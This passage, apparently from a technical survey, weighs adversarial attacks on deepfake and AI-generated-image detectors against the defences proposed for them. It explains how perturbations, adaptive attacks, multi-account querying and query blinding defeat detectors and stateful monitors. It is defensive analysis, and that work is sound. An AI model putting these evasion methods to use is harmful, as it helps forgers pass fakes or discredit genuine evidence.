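Here π is the share of fakes among all images, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. If 1% of images are fake, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of real photographs, 48% of its flags are right, three times the figure in the table's first row. False alarms matter this much because real photographs far outnumber fakes. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of several detectors had a false positive rate 9.4 times that of a single detector. If 1% of images were fake, 57% of the single detector's flags would be right, compared with 13% of the combination's.

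The true share of fakes varies widely between uses. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) classified 0.052% of nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures as AI-generated. If that was the true share, fewer than 1% of the example detector's flags would be correct. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports Farid's estimate that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. At that share, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct, but nearly one in ten of the images it passed would be fake. The two figures cover very different material, and the second is one expert's estimate, so an operator can't use either in place of its own count.

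A detector's overall accuracy can hide its false alarms. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), 79% of the test images were fakes, and one model reached 71% accuracy even though it flagged all 21 real images as fake. False alarms may also be more common in use than in tests. *Deepfakes* (2025) argues that the "real" images in common test collections are mostly old and low-resolution. They predate the automatic enhancement in current phones, which a detector could mistake for a sign that an image was AI-generated.

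In the table's first row, a pass makes a fake about ten times less likely, so Jia and colleagues go too far in holding that failing to find signs of manipulation is not evidence that an image is authentic. Their rule is sensible for an image that somebody badly wants to get past the detector, because its maker is the most likely to have perturbed it or picked an unfamiliar generator. A platform's average is therefore a poor guide to a single picture that might decide an election or a trial. Jia and colleagues recommend using flags to prompt a closer look, which also suits a detector whose flags are mostly wrong.

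### Hours and months

Whoever moves second can respond to what the other side has done. If a platform deploys its detector first, the forger needs to find only one weakness, while the platform has to guard against every attack. If the forger commits to a method first, the platform can build a detector to recognise it.

Carlini and Farid think the order in which the forger and defender act depends mainly on the timescale. Over hours or days, the forger can adapt to the detector and has the advantage. Over months or years, the defender learns the forger's technique and can re-examine old images, as a fact-checking organisation might do with historical news photographs. But a tweet gets much of its attention within minutes, so on social media most of the damage may be done before the defender can respond.

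Gilmer and colleagues explain that the defender gains an advantage later because any fixed procedure for making deceptive images produces a statistical pattern, and a defender who collects enough of the images can train a new model to recognise it. Retraining fails against a forger who recalculates the perturbation for each new model, since the pattern then changes with the defence. But the perturbation in an archived image is fixed. Its maker aimed it at an older detector, so it may not work on a newer one.

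Scanning a file again later is possible only if the defender kept it as it arrived. The new scan will also raise false alarms. If the false alarm rate is 5%, it will flag about 50,000 photographs in an archive of a million genuine ones. A historian can realistically wait for a later scan, and a court or criminal investigator often can too. But it does little for a bank that has already paid out a loan, or for voters who saw a fake on the eve of an election.

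### Genuine images that look fake

An attacker may instead want a real image to look generated. *AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) calls this a forgery attack, as distinct from a removal attack, which makes a generated image pass as real. Carlini and Farid's reverse attack was a forgery attack, and it needed larger changes to the image, though they were still invisible. Someone caught on camera doing wrong could use such an attack to dismiss the evidence as fake.

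A detector can classify a genuine photograph as synthetic even without a calculated perturbation. In *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*, Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024) passed about 1,000 genuine portraits through the autoencoders of four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion, without asking for any change to the picture. The copies looked almost identical to the originals, but a detector that had not been trained on such copies classified the large majority as synthetic. Mandelli and colleagues call this laundering, although it adds traces of generation, whereas ordinary laundering weakens them.

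Mandelli and colleagues are chiefly concerned about images of abuse, which an offender could re-encode so that a detector classifies them as synthetic. Re-encoding also badly damaged the traces that identify the camera model. As a remedy, they trained a second detector to examine the images the first one flags and separate re-encoded photographs from wholly generated pictures. It performed well on compressed and resized images.

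A person who only wants to sow doubt about a genuine picture can rely on ordinary false alarms. Suppose ten public detectors each wrongly flag 5% of photographs, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one flags the picture is 40%, and the person can publish that result and omit the other nine. Detectors with similar training data will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure, but the person can also try slightly altered copies of the picture.

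Well-known tools do make such errors. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. The people who had posted the images denied this, and Google then updated the tool. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) warns that people can use wrong results from public detectors to discredit real photographs. This adds to what researchers call the liar's dividend, in which genuine evidence becomes easier to dismiss as fake as fakes become more common.

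People already distrust real pictures, so a liar could dismiss one as fake without a detector's help. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), lay participants judged ten categories of images of the kind used as legal evidence. They wrongly rejected more than 27.5% of the genuine images in every category, and 51.3% of the genuine receipts. When a detector wrongly flags a real image, it gives such doubts a technical justification.

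Someone who tampers with a genuine image so that a detector flags it as fake often controls only a copy, a weakness that evasion lacks. If the photographer can produce the original file, an examiner can test that instead. The danger is greatest when no trusted original exists, or when the person who benefits from the denial also took the picture, as an abuser may have.

### False security and raised cost

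Carlini and Farid warn that a vulnerable detector may be worse than none, because a fake that passes gains credibility. They also argue that a detector is valuable even if a committed adversary can defeat it, since it would have made the Walz prank harder for the 17-year-old behind it.

The warning depends on people treating an unflagged image as checked, and there is some evidence that they do. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Labelling the AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims posted with them. But it also made people more likely to believe false claims posted with human-made images, and more hesitant about true claims posted with labelled images.

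Research on warnings about misinformation has found a similar "implied truth effect". According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), items without a warning gain credibility even after researchers explain the labelling policy. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the extra credibility went to human-made images, not to fakes that a detector had missed. Viewers see no label in either case, so missed fakes probably benefit too.

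The case for making attacks harder comes from computer security, where engineers try to make an attack take more effort than it is worth, since they rarely expect to make a system impossible to break. This principle is known as work factor. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) apply it to machine learning after attacking deployed systems with millions of users. Attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every component. Gilmer and colleagues similarly note that imperfect malware classifiers can be useful against unsophisticated attackers with little to gain.

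Detectors can also help people who are already suspicious. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) cites an earlier experiment in which people looking for deepfakes were right 66% of the time on their own and 73% with a model's help. A fake that also fooled the model would remove or reverse that benefit.

A rough calculation can weigh the two effects against each other. Let R be the share of fakes that the detector prevents from doing harm, and b the proportional increase in the harm that each remaining fake does because people trust it more. If all fakes would otherwise be equally harmful, the detector reduces the total harm as long as

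(1 − R) × (1 + b) < 1, or b < R / (1 − R)

At an R of 90%, each missed fake would have to do ten times as much harm as before to cancel the benefit of catching the others. If half of the fakes carry a perturbation, R falls to about 45%, and each missed fake would have to do only 1.8 times as much harm. If all of them do, a 0.1% increase in the harm from each missed fake would make the detector worse than having none, even without counting the harm from false alarms.

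R can be much lower than the catch rate. A forger who keeps uploading until something passes loses some time but still does the harm, so R should count only fakes whose makers give up or run out of accounts. A student playing a prank may well give up, but an organised campaign probably will not.

The argument that detectors help by making fakes take more effort therefore applies best to bulk moderation, where many fakes come from people with little at stake. False security is the greater danger when a single important image is being verified, such as a photograph leaked to a newsroom or a selfie from a bank applicant. The forger then has good reason to put effort into an attack that gets the image past the detector.

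## Defences built into the detector

An operator who expects determined forgers can try to make the detector itself harder to fool. Researchers have trained detectors on attacked images, cleaned images before classifying them, combined a detector's votes on noisy copies of an image, divided the evidence among several models, and let detectors decline to answer. Most of these defences did well in their developers' own tests, but few have been tested against a strong adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and calculates the perturbation to overcome it.

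### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a detector learns from attacked images with their correct labels. The standard form combines two calculations:

minimise over θ the average of [the largest L(f(x + δ), y) for any ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

Here θ stands for the detector's weights, y for the correct label of the image x, and L for the error. The inner calculation searches for the perturbation δ that raises the error most within the budget ε, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). The outer one adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed image. The search then starts again, because a perturbation that caused a mistake with the old weights may not cause one with the new weights. Each step of the search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so training with a ten-step search takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

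For their benchmark at Thales, Serrano and colleagues used a version that needs less computation. They prepared the attacked images in advance and retrained each detector from scratch on 80% clean and 20% attacked images. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the benchmark's three attacks (PGD, FGSM and FPBA). "Known model" means the attacker used the same kind of detector as the defender.

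| Attacked images in training | Known model, FaceForensics++ | Different model, FaceForensics++ | Known model, Celeb-DF | Different model, Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD only | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FPBA only | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| Three attacks, made on the same kind of detector | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Three attacks, made on all five detectors | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

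Training on three attacks cut the attack success rate against a known model from 85.7% to 1.1% on the collection used for training. The most varied training, in the last row, did slightly worse on the same test (5.2%) but much better against perturbations made on a different model.

On Celeb-DF, attacks succeeded slightly more often after the same two kinds of training than without any defence. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors overfitted to the perturbations they had seen. On clean images, the detectors' AUC stayed between 94.3% and 95.5% on FaceForensics++, compared with 95.4% before training, and rose from 79.8% to as much as 82.9% on Celeb-DF.

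The paper's text makes training on PGD alone look better than it was. It compares the 20.2%, an average over three attacks, with 99.6%, the success rate of PGD by itself. The matching average is 85.7%. The paper's figures for relative improvement repeat this mismatch wherever training used a single attack, and on Celeb-DF the mismatch reverses the results. By those figures, PGD training reduced attack success there by 10.3%, but the average rose from 53% to 58.4%. FPBA training seems to have increased attack success by the same measure, but the average fell from 53% to 47.5%.

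The detectors were also vulnerable to attacks missing from their training. When Serrano and colleagues trained on two attacks and tested the third, the third succeeded 30% to 36% of the time on FaceForensics++ when the attacker knew the model. On Celeb-DF, each omitted attack succeeded more often than it had against undefended detectors. Training on FGSM alone reduced FGSM's success rate to 1.4% or less on every detector, but PGD, which repeats much the same calculation in small steps, still succeeded about half the time.

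Even the 1.1% is not a worst-case result, because Serrano and colleagues calculated all the test perturbations on the undefended detectors and reused them on the retrained ones. They call this a "total white box case", but an attacker who knew the retrained detector's parameters would calculate new perturbations for it, and the benchmark includes no such adaptive attack.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, had far less success with adversarial training. They applied several versions of it to six detectors, using ProGAN images and the GenImage collection, and accuracy stayed at around 50% or lower on both clean and attacked images. Adversarial training did not cause this collapse in a network that distinguished dogs from cats.

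They explain the difference with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Z be the features that the detector extracts from a clean image, ΔZ the change in them that a perturbation causes, and Y the correct label. Then, approximately,

I(Z + ΔZ; Y) ≈ I(Z; Y) + I(ΔZ; Y | Z)

The left side measures how much information the attacked image's features carry about the label. Adversarial training kept the last term low for both tasks. In the detector, however, I(Z; Y) also stayed near zero, so even a clean image's features carried almost no information about whether it was fake. One possible explanation is that a small perturbation leaves a cat recognisable but can erase most of the evidence of forgery, so the network has nothing dependable to learn.

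The Thales detectors may have escaped this collapse because most of their training images were clean and the attacked ones stayed the same throughout training. The detectors could keep relying on the usual faint traces while also learning to recognise a few known perturbations. That would also explain why they were so poorly protected against other attacks and on another image collection.

In 2020, Carlini and Farid expected such difficulties. They pointed out that adversarial training gives only limited robustness on ordinary image classification, and that detecting synthetic images is a harder task.

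Some researchers have changed what the detector learns from. Mavali and colleagues built a detector on robust CLIP features and found that it resisted perturbations better, though they describe this as only a partial remedy. *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) combines adversarial training with a diffusion model that reconstructs both clean and perturbed images. The detector is trained on the differences between each image and its reconstruction. Jiang and colleagues showed by attacking DIRE that such differences are not robust in themselves, so any protection would have to come from the adversarial training.

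### Why fixed attacks are weak tests

According to Carlini and Farid, almost all the defences proposed for ordinary image classifiers failed, with accuracy falling to 0% even under small perturbations. Many had looked effective at first because their developers tested them with attacks that weren't designed to defeat them.

Suppose a developer adds a check u to a detector with the score f, and the system rejects an image if either value is high. A standard attack lowers f and pays no attention to u, so the check may catch every perturbed image. An attacker who knows about the check can instead minimise

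f(x + δ) + c × u(x + δ)

where the constant c sets how much weight the check receives. The defence is useful only if it is hard to make both values low at once, and the standard attack provides no evidence about that.

Other defences interfere with the attacker's gradient, for instance by processing the image randomly before classifying it. A standard attack then fails because it follows a misleading gradient, although harmful perturbations still exist. An attacker can average the gradient over many randomly processed versions of the image, much as Hussain and colleagues did to make perturbations survive compression.

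Testing a defence against its developer's own adaptive attack gives better evidence of robustness than testing it against a fixed attack, but the result is not conclusive. Developers may overlook the best attack on their own work, and they have little incentive to look for it.

### Limiting sensitivity

In *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*, Gandhi and Jain (2020) tried two defences on detectors for face-swapped pictures of celebrities. They used 5,000 real and 5,000 fake images, three quarters for training and the rest for testing.

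The first defence, Lipschitz regularisation, makes the detector less sensitive to its input. In a linear detector, the damage from a perturbation is proportional to the average size of the weights, so gentler slopes should help. Gandhi and Jain therefore added a penalty for steep slopes to the quantity that training minimises:

training error + λ × average squared slope of the scores

They trained four ResNet-18s, with λ set to 5, 50, 500 and 5,000, and attacked each one. They used FGSM with a limit of about 5/255, and Carlini and Wagner's slower attack, which looks for a perturbation of small Euclidean size. The table gives the share of perturbed fakes that the detector still caught.

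| Attack | No defence | Average of the four versions | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, made on another network | 20.8% | 31.5% | 53.2% |
| FGSM, made on the same network | 7.5% | 12.5% | 26.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner, made on another network | 4.6% | 14.3% | 19.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, made on the same network | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

Accuracy on clean images averaged 93.2%, the same as without the defence. The best results came from different values of λ, and an operator could not know in advance which value an attack would require. The version with the heaviest penalty detected only 1.9% of the FGSM images generated using the same network, fewer than the undefended detector.

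The attacks in the same-network tests count as adaptive because they used the gradients of the regularised detector. The defence clearly failed against them, and Gandhi and Jain themselves consider its performance impractical. It may have failed because a gentle slope helps only if scores stay far from the threshold. Halving all of a network's scores also halves its slopes, but leaves the network just as easy to fool.

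### Restoring images before classification

Gandhi and Jain's other defence tries to remove the perturbation before the detector examines the image. It uses Deep Image Prior, a restoration technique that needs no training data. An untrained generative network starts from random input and gradually learns to reproduce that image. It tends to learn natural shapes and textures before fine noise, so if the process stops at the right moment, the output reproduces the picture without the perturbation. The detector then classifies this output.

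Gandhi and Jain stopped after 6,000 rounds. The copies were slightly blurred, so they first retrained the detector on data in which about 40% of the images were blurry.

The method was tested on only 100 images: 80 perturbed fakes, half of which had fooled the detector, ten unperturbed fakes and ten real photographs. At the normal threshold, the system caught all 90 fakes but correctly classified only seven of the ten photographs as real. With a threshold that made it less likely to label images fake, it caught 88 of the fakes, including 38 of the 40 that had fooled the detector, and correctly classified nine photographs.

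These results are promising on the fakes but provide almost no reliable information about false alarms, since one photograph changes the rate by ten percentage points. Gandhi and Jain also chose 6,000 rounds after trying values from 2,500 to 7,500. If they tried those values on the same images, the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new images.

Each image took nearly 30 minutes on a Tesla K80, a graphics processor that was already several years old. A platform receiving a million images a day would need about 21,000 of these processors running constantly. Newer hardware would reduce that number, but a newsroom with a single important photograph could accept the wait much more easily than a platform could.

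The attacks targeted only the classifier, so restoration has not been tested against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could look for a perturbation made of broader patterns, which the network would reproduce early along with the rest of the picture. This perturbation might have to be larger or more visible, and calculating it through thousands of rounds of restoration would take a lot of computing power. These difficulties could deter some attackers, but the attack might still work.

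### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds strong random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority verdict. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the first tight guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The guarantee applies to any classifier, however large. Carlini and Farid name randomised smoothing and adversarial training as the two most effective defences for large images.

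The guarantee rests on how much two clouds of noisy copies overlap. A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud slightly, but if the noise is strong, most of the new cloud covers the same ground as the old one, so most of the votes have to stay the same. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of votes for the winning verdict. A perturbation of Euclidean size r can reduce that share, at worst, to

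Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The verdict cannot change while this share is above one half, which gives the guaranteed radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.25 and a vote share p of 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58. No perturbation smaller than R can change the verdict, even if the attacker knows the defence and adapts to it.

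This radius is nearly six times 0.1, the Euclidean size of the perturbations at which Carlini and Farid's target caught only 0.1% of fakes. Their attack on the lowest-order bits of up to 11% of the pixels would also fall inside the radius, because its size is at most 0.50. But changing every value in a 224-by-224 image by 1/255 produces a perturbation of size 1.52, and changing every value by 8/255 produces one of about 12. The guarantee would not cover most of the perturbations in recent experiments.

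Randomised smoothing also requires a lot of computation, because the operator has to estimate the vote share from a sample and each vote is a separate run of the detector. With σ = 0.25, 100 unanimous votes guarantee a radius of about 0.37 with 99.9% confidence, and 1,000 raise it to 0.62.

The biggest doubt about smoothing is whether a detector could still find the faint traces of forgery under the added noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 typically shifts each pixel value by tens of steps out of 255, whereas the perturbations that defeated the detector Carlini and Farid attacked shifted values by a single step or less. Even the much weaker random noise in *RAID* lowered detectors' AUC. Training on noisy images would help, and a trace that repeats across the whole image can survive more noise than one in a small area, since the detector can combine evidence from many pixels. But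 the guarantee applies to wrong verdicts as well as right ones, so a smoothed detector that called every image real would be perfectly stable yet detect no forgeries.

The guaranteed radius also has a limit that no amount of training can remove. Suppose a change of Euclidean size D would remove every trace from a fake, so that the detector should classify the result as real. The guaranteed radii around the fake and the cleaned image cannot add up to more than D, or some images would have to be classified as both fake and real. For both radii to be 0.58, D must be at least 1.16, or about three quarters of a step per value if the trace covers the whole image evenly. As generators improve and leave weaker traces, D shrinks, and so does the protection that any defence can offer.

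*Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) likewise reports a fundamental trade-off between reliability and robustness for deepfake detectors that work as classifiers.

Carlini and Farid suggested in 2020 studying randomised smoothing on synthetic images. Published tests of the method on deepfake detectors are still hard to find, so it is unclear how much accuracy a detector would lose to achieve a useful certified radius.

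### Ensembles over different frequencies

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models and is meant to force an attacker to fool more than one. However, models trained for the same task often rely on the same fragile features, so a single perturbation may fool them all. In *D4*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this by giving each model different evidence.

The detector built by Hooda and colleagues converts an image into its frequency spectrum and divides the frequencies into separate sets. Each model receives one set, with all other frequencies set to zero. The models can work with only part of the spectrum because generators leave traces throughout it. They found that a simple classifier could detect fakes well from a random 6% of the frequencies, but not from small random subsets of pixels.

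Dividing the frequencies carelessly among the models could leave one model with most of those that are easy to attack. Hooda and colleagues therefore attacked sample fakes, ranked the frequencies by how much each contributed to the attack, and assigned them to the models in turn. They also applied adversarial training to every model. The ensemble either takes a majority vote or labels an image fake if at least one model does.

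They also calculated how many independent directions an attacker could use to change an image. If the n models are about equally sensitive and any one of them can flag a fake, the number is approximately

k ≈ ε²‖g‖² / (n × γ²)

Here ε is the Euclidean budget, ‖g‖ is the steepness of one model's error, and γ is the rise in error needed to fool it. An attacker facing four models has a quarter as many directions to use as with one. This makes a blind search harder but does much less against someone who can compute gradients. The smallest perturbation that works grows only with the square root of n, the number of models, so using four models only doubles it.

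In the experiments, attackers who could query the detector but not see its parameters succeeded against D4 28% of the time, compared with more than 90% for other defences. Hooda and colleagues also tested attacks adapted to D4's use of frequencies and to post-processing, a more demanding test than most defences face. They left white-box attacks to future work because defending against them is an unsolved problem for image classifiers in general. The evidence therefore supports D4 only for detectors whose parameters are secret.

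The voting rule also affects false alarms. If one model is enough to flag an image, the models' false alarms accumulate, just as they do for someone who tries several public detectors. A majority vote avoids most of these false alarms, but it lets an attacker succeed without fooling every model.

### Declining to answer

A detector that recognises when it is out of its depth could pass the image to a person instead of guessing. Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, built such a system around a network trained on images from Stable Diffusion. They estimated its uncertainty in three ways:

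- Fisher information, which measures how strongly an image would pull on the weights of the network's final layers
- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 20 times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary
- a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as an image's features become less like those in the training data

An optimisation procedure then combined these measures into one weighted score and chose the threshold above which the system declines to answer.

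The researchers used FGSM and PGD to attack 8,000 fake and 8,000 real images, with full knowledge of the network. The strongest PGD attack made the network classify every fake as real. Averaged over all the attacks, the system withheld 61% of wrong verdicts and kept 92% of correct ones when it used the combined score. With the Gaussian process alone, it withheld 80% of wrong verdicts and kept 84% of correct ones.

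On clean pictures from the familiar generator, the combined score declined about a third of correct verdicts, whereas the Gaussian process alone declined about 3%. For genuine photographs, the shares were about 32% and 4%. A platform that received a million genuine photographs a day would have to send more than 300,000 to reviewers under the combined score, and about 40,000 under the Gaussian process. The combined score did better with most unfamiliar generators. On Midjourney images, for example, it declined 87% of the wrong verdicts on fakes, compared with 40% for the Gaussian process, though it also declined nearly all the correct ones.

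The Gaussian process caught almost every error that PGD caused but only 51% to 67% of those caused by FGSM, a weaker attack. PGD probably pushes an image's features so far that they no longer resemble any training data. An attacker could avoid this by stopping as soon as the classifier labels the fake as real, or by designing the attack to keep the uncertainty score low as well. Yumlembam and colleagues attacked only the classifier, so they did not test their system against an adaptive attack.

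Zhang and colleagues use uncertainty to correct verdicts instead of withholding them. Their defence, TRIM, works with existing detectors and needs no training. It measures the entropy of the detector's answer, which is highest when the detector is undecided and close to zero when it is certain. They noticed that white-box attacks tend to make a detector unusually certain of the wrong answer, while query-based attacks tend to leave it undecided. TRIM therefore reverses the verdict if the entropy is unusually low or high. Otherwise, it blurs, crops and sometimes mirrors the image, and reverses the verdict if this changes the detector's answer too much.

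The researchers added the second step because they had designed an adaptive attack that keeps the entropy in the normal range, either by using very small perturbations or by controlling the scores directly. They report that TRIM outperformed the best existing defence by 33.88% on ProGAN images and 28.91% on GenImage, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Testing against an adaptive attack is better than testing against a fixed one, but the rule for reversing verdicts may have created another weakness. An attacker could make a fake look more obviously fake until the detector's confidence is abnormally high, and TRIM would then label it real. A system that declined to answer in such cases would avoid this problem.

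*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) reverses the task by certifying images as real only when it can do so safely and leaving the rest uncertified. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 1% of generated images would be certified. Under that limit, the existing detectors they compared could certify almost no authentic images. At their default thresholds, seven of those detectors correctly classified at least 96% of authentic images but no more than 5.5% of generated ones, which means they labelled nearly every image real.

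The new method compares an image with several generators and certifies it only if it passes a threshold for each of them. A perturbation therefore has to satisfy several conditions instead of one, which could make attacks harder. But an attacker can pursue several objectives at once, as *RAID* did when it attacked up to seven detectors together. The 1% limit also applies to ordinary generated images and, unlike the radius in randomised smoothing, does not guarantee protection against images altered to pass.

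### Using perturbations as evidence

In *RA-Det*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) judge whether an image is fake by its response to perturbation. They found that slight changes to an image shifted the features extracted by a large pretrained network more for generated images than for photographs. They connect this with generators' tendency to memorise their training data, and prove a lower bound on the difference under certain assumptions about the network.

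RA-Det contains a small network that learns which perturbation best brings out the difference between real and fake images. The detector adds this perturbation to the image, passes the original and perturbed versions through the pretrained network DINOv3, and compares the two sets of features. Training penalises the detector unless the perturbation changes the features of real images less than those of fakes by a set margin. Two other parts of the detector examine the image's content and its fine-grained noise.

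RA-Det, trained only on ProGAN fakes, averaged 93.5% accuracy over 16 generators, compared with 85.7% for the next best detector. Its accuracy fell to 85.7% without the part that compares features, and to 86.1% when random noise replaced the learned perturbation. It takes about 25 milliseconds per image, only slightly longer than comparable detectors. It was least accurate on a set of synthetic faces (72%), which is a drawback for checking profile pictures.

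RA-Det, short for "robustness asymmetry detection", is not yet a proven defence against adversarial attacks. The researchers tested it on compressed and blurred images but left adversarial attacks, both fixed and adaptive, to future work. To evade it, an attacker would need a fake whose features stay stable when RA-Det perturbs the image. The attacker could compute gradients for this goal, because DINOv3 is public and every part of the detector is a neural network. This might be harder than fooling an ordinary detector, because the fake would have to be stable as well as look real to the network, but only an adaptive attack could establish that.

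## Defences around the detector

Operators can limit what attackers learn from a fallible detector and check its results against other evidence. These measures do not change the model, so they do not reduce its accuracy, but several of them hinder only attackers who need the detector's outputs.

### Limiting what outsiders learn

The simplest measure is to let fewer people use the detector. Raff and colleagues suggest asking for a credit card or a cryptographic key before granting access, and argue that bypassing this check should take more effort or risk than attacking the model. Vetting also turns away some people with a good reason to check a picture, such as a freelance journalist with no employer to vouch for them.

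The operator can also return a verdict instead of a score. This hinders attacks that need scores and slows the training of a surrogate on the detector's answers, because a real-or-fake verdict carries at most one bit of information, while a score in whole percentage points can carry nearly seven. The people who copied ProofPoint's email filter had an easier task because, as Raff and colleagues describe, the product wrote useful metadata into the emails it processed. However, a bare verdict also prevents honest users from seeing which cases are doubtful.

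Evtimov and colleagues recommend that a system stop processing inputs and giving answers after several "wrong" ones. Attackers seldom succeed on the first attempt, so an early lockout would end many attacks.

| Measure | What it hinders most | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting users | Anonymous querying | A vetted user may misuse or lose an account |
| Verdicts without scores | Score-based attacks and training a surrogate on the answers | Some attacks need only labels |
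| Query limits and lockouts | Long searches | Someone with many accounts gets many allowances |
| Monitoring for similar queries | Repeated changes to one image | Queries that look unrelated |

None of these measures stops a transfer attack, which needs only one submission. Withholding the detector's outputs can make the attacker's surrogate worse, but the attacker can use public data or a public model instead.

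### Monitoring for runs of similar queries

Most classifiers judge each image separately and keep no memory of earlier ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries, because an attacker who is searching for a perturbation submits many versions of the same picture. A second network reduces each image x to a short list of numbers, h(x), that is similar for images that look alike. The monitor finds the k most similar images among the account's earlier queries, q₁ to qₖ, and raises an alarm if

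[d(h(x), h(q₁)) + … + d(h(x), h(qₖ))] / k < t

Here d is the distance between two lists and t is the alarm threshold. The operator can then reject the query or ban the account.

A monitor that checks each account's query history separately can miss an attacker who spreads queries across many accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that an earlier monitor of this kind had run only on small datasets, and that it caught only a small share of the queries in an attack because it cleared its memory after each alarm to save computation. The paper's own monitor, also called Blacklight, converts each image into a set of short fingerprints. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), it compares these fingerprints across all accounts, on the assumption that attackers can easily create new accounts. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against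 Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that such defences have cut the success rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0%.

Those attacks did not account for the monitor. In the paper that introduced their defence, Chen and colleagues also presented a way round it, called query blinding. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that later attackers adjusted the direction and size of their changes to keep successive queries just dissimilar enough to avoid detection. It proposes examining the relationships among many queries, because comparing images in pairs is easy to evade and prone to false alarms.

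False alarms could be a serious problem for a deepfake detector. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* gives the example of stills from a security camera, which resemble one another for innocent reasons. Frames from one video are also similar. When a suspicious picture spreads online, hundreds of people may submit slightly different copies within an hour, and a monitor that compares queries across accounts could mistake these for one attacker's queries. Comparing queries only within each account avoids this but makes the monitor vulnerable again to an attacker who uses multiple accounts.

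Another kind of monitor counts how many of an account's images fall close to the boundary between real and fake, where attackers do much of their searching. The same paper warns that an attacker who has reached the boundary is probably close to success. A fact-checker who submits only doubtful pictures might also get unusually many borderline results.

### Secrecy

Carlini and Farid reject secrecy as a defence because their perturbations fooled a detector they had never queried. Evtimov and colleagues observed, however, that designers of machine learning systems prefer to obscure how their systems work. Designers have a sound reason to do so, because computing gradients from a model's parameters is still the most efficient way to attack it. Publishing the parameters therefore makes strictly stronger attacks possible.

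Many security experts favour publishing the design of ordinary software. Outsiders can then find flaws that its makers missed, and the makers have to build something that stays secure once attackers know how it works, as they eventually may. This argument applies only partly to detectors, because an outsider who finds a flaw in a program can usually expect a patch, but nobody knows how to patch a detector against all perturbations.

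Secrecy also limits how customers can test a detector. A bank or newsroom that buys a closed detector can measure its errors on ordinary images but can't run a white-box test. One compromise is to let selected outsiders examine the model under supervision. Siva Kumar and colleagues point to the secure "transparency centers" where companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei let visitors inspect source code, and suggest extending the idea to machine learning.

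An operator can reasonably keep its detector's parameters secret, but it should not rely on that secrecy. The attacks on Chrome's phishing protection and Gmail's file classifier both used models that the public could obtain. An operator should at least test what an attacker could do with the parameters before assuming that nobody will get them.

### Borrowing from secure software development

Siva Kumar and colleagues found a precedent in Microsoft's history. In 2001, a computer worm called CodeRed exploited a one-line error in the company's web server. Early the next year, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs. This work led to a set of practices called the Security Development Lifecycle. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database software. Other things also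 changed between those versions, so the practices may not explain the whole decline.

The researchers proposed adapting these practices to machine learning. Developers and security analysts would share a searchable catalogue of attacks, modelled on the one MITRE keeps for ordinary cyberattacks. Automated tests would attack the model whenever its developers changed it. A red team, an independent group that tries to break the system by any means, would then help estimate how likely a real attack was.

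Siva Kumar and colleagues recommend that developers carry out the attacks they fear most against their own system and check whether the logs show each one. For a deepfake detector, a query-based attack should appear as a run of related submissions. A transfer attack leaves a single entry with a low score, just as a genuine photograph would, so the operator would have to keep the submitted file to have any chance of recognising the attack later.

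They also wanted researchers to register weaknesses in models the way they register software flaws. A software flaw gets an identification number in a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and a severity score out of ten. It was unclear how to score a weakness in a model, or how a company could scan its systems for one.

After an attack, the operator has to work out which other systems it affected, contain it and find the cause. Investigators might need the model file, the queries, the training data or records from the surrounding software, but in 2020 nobody had established which to collect for which attack.

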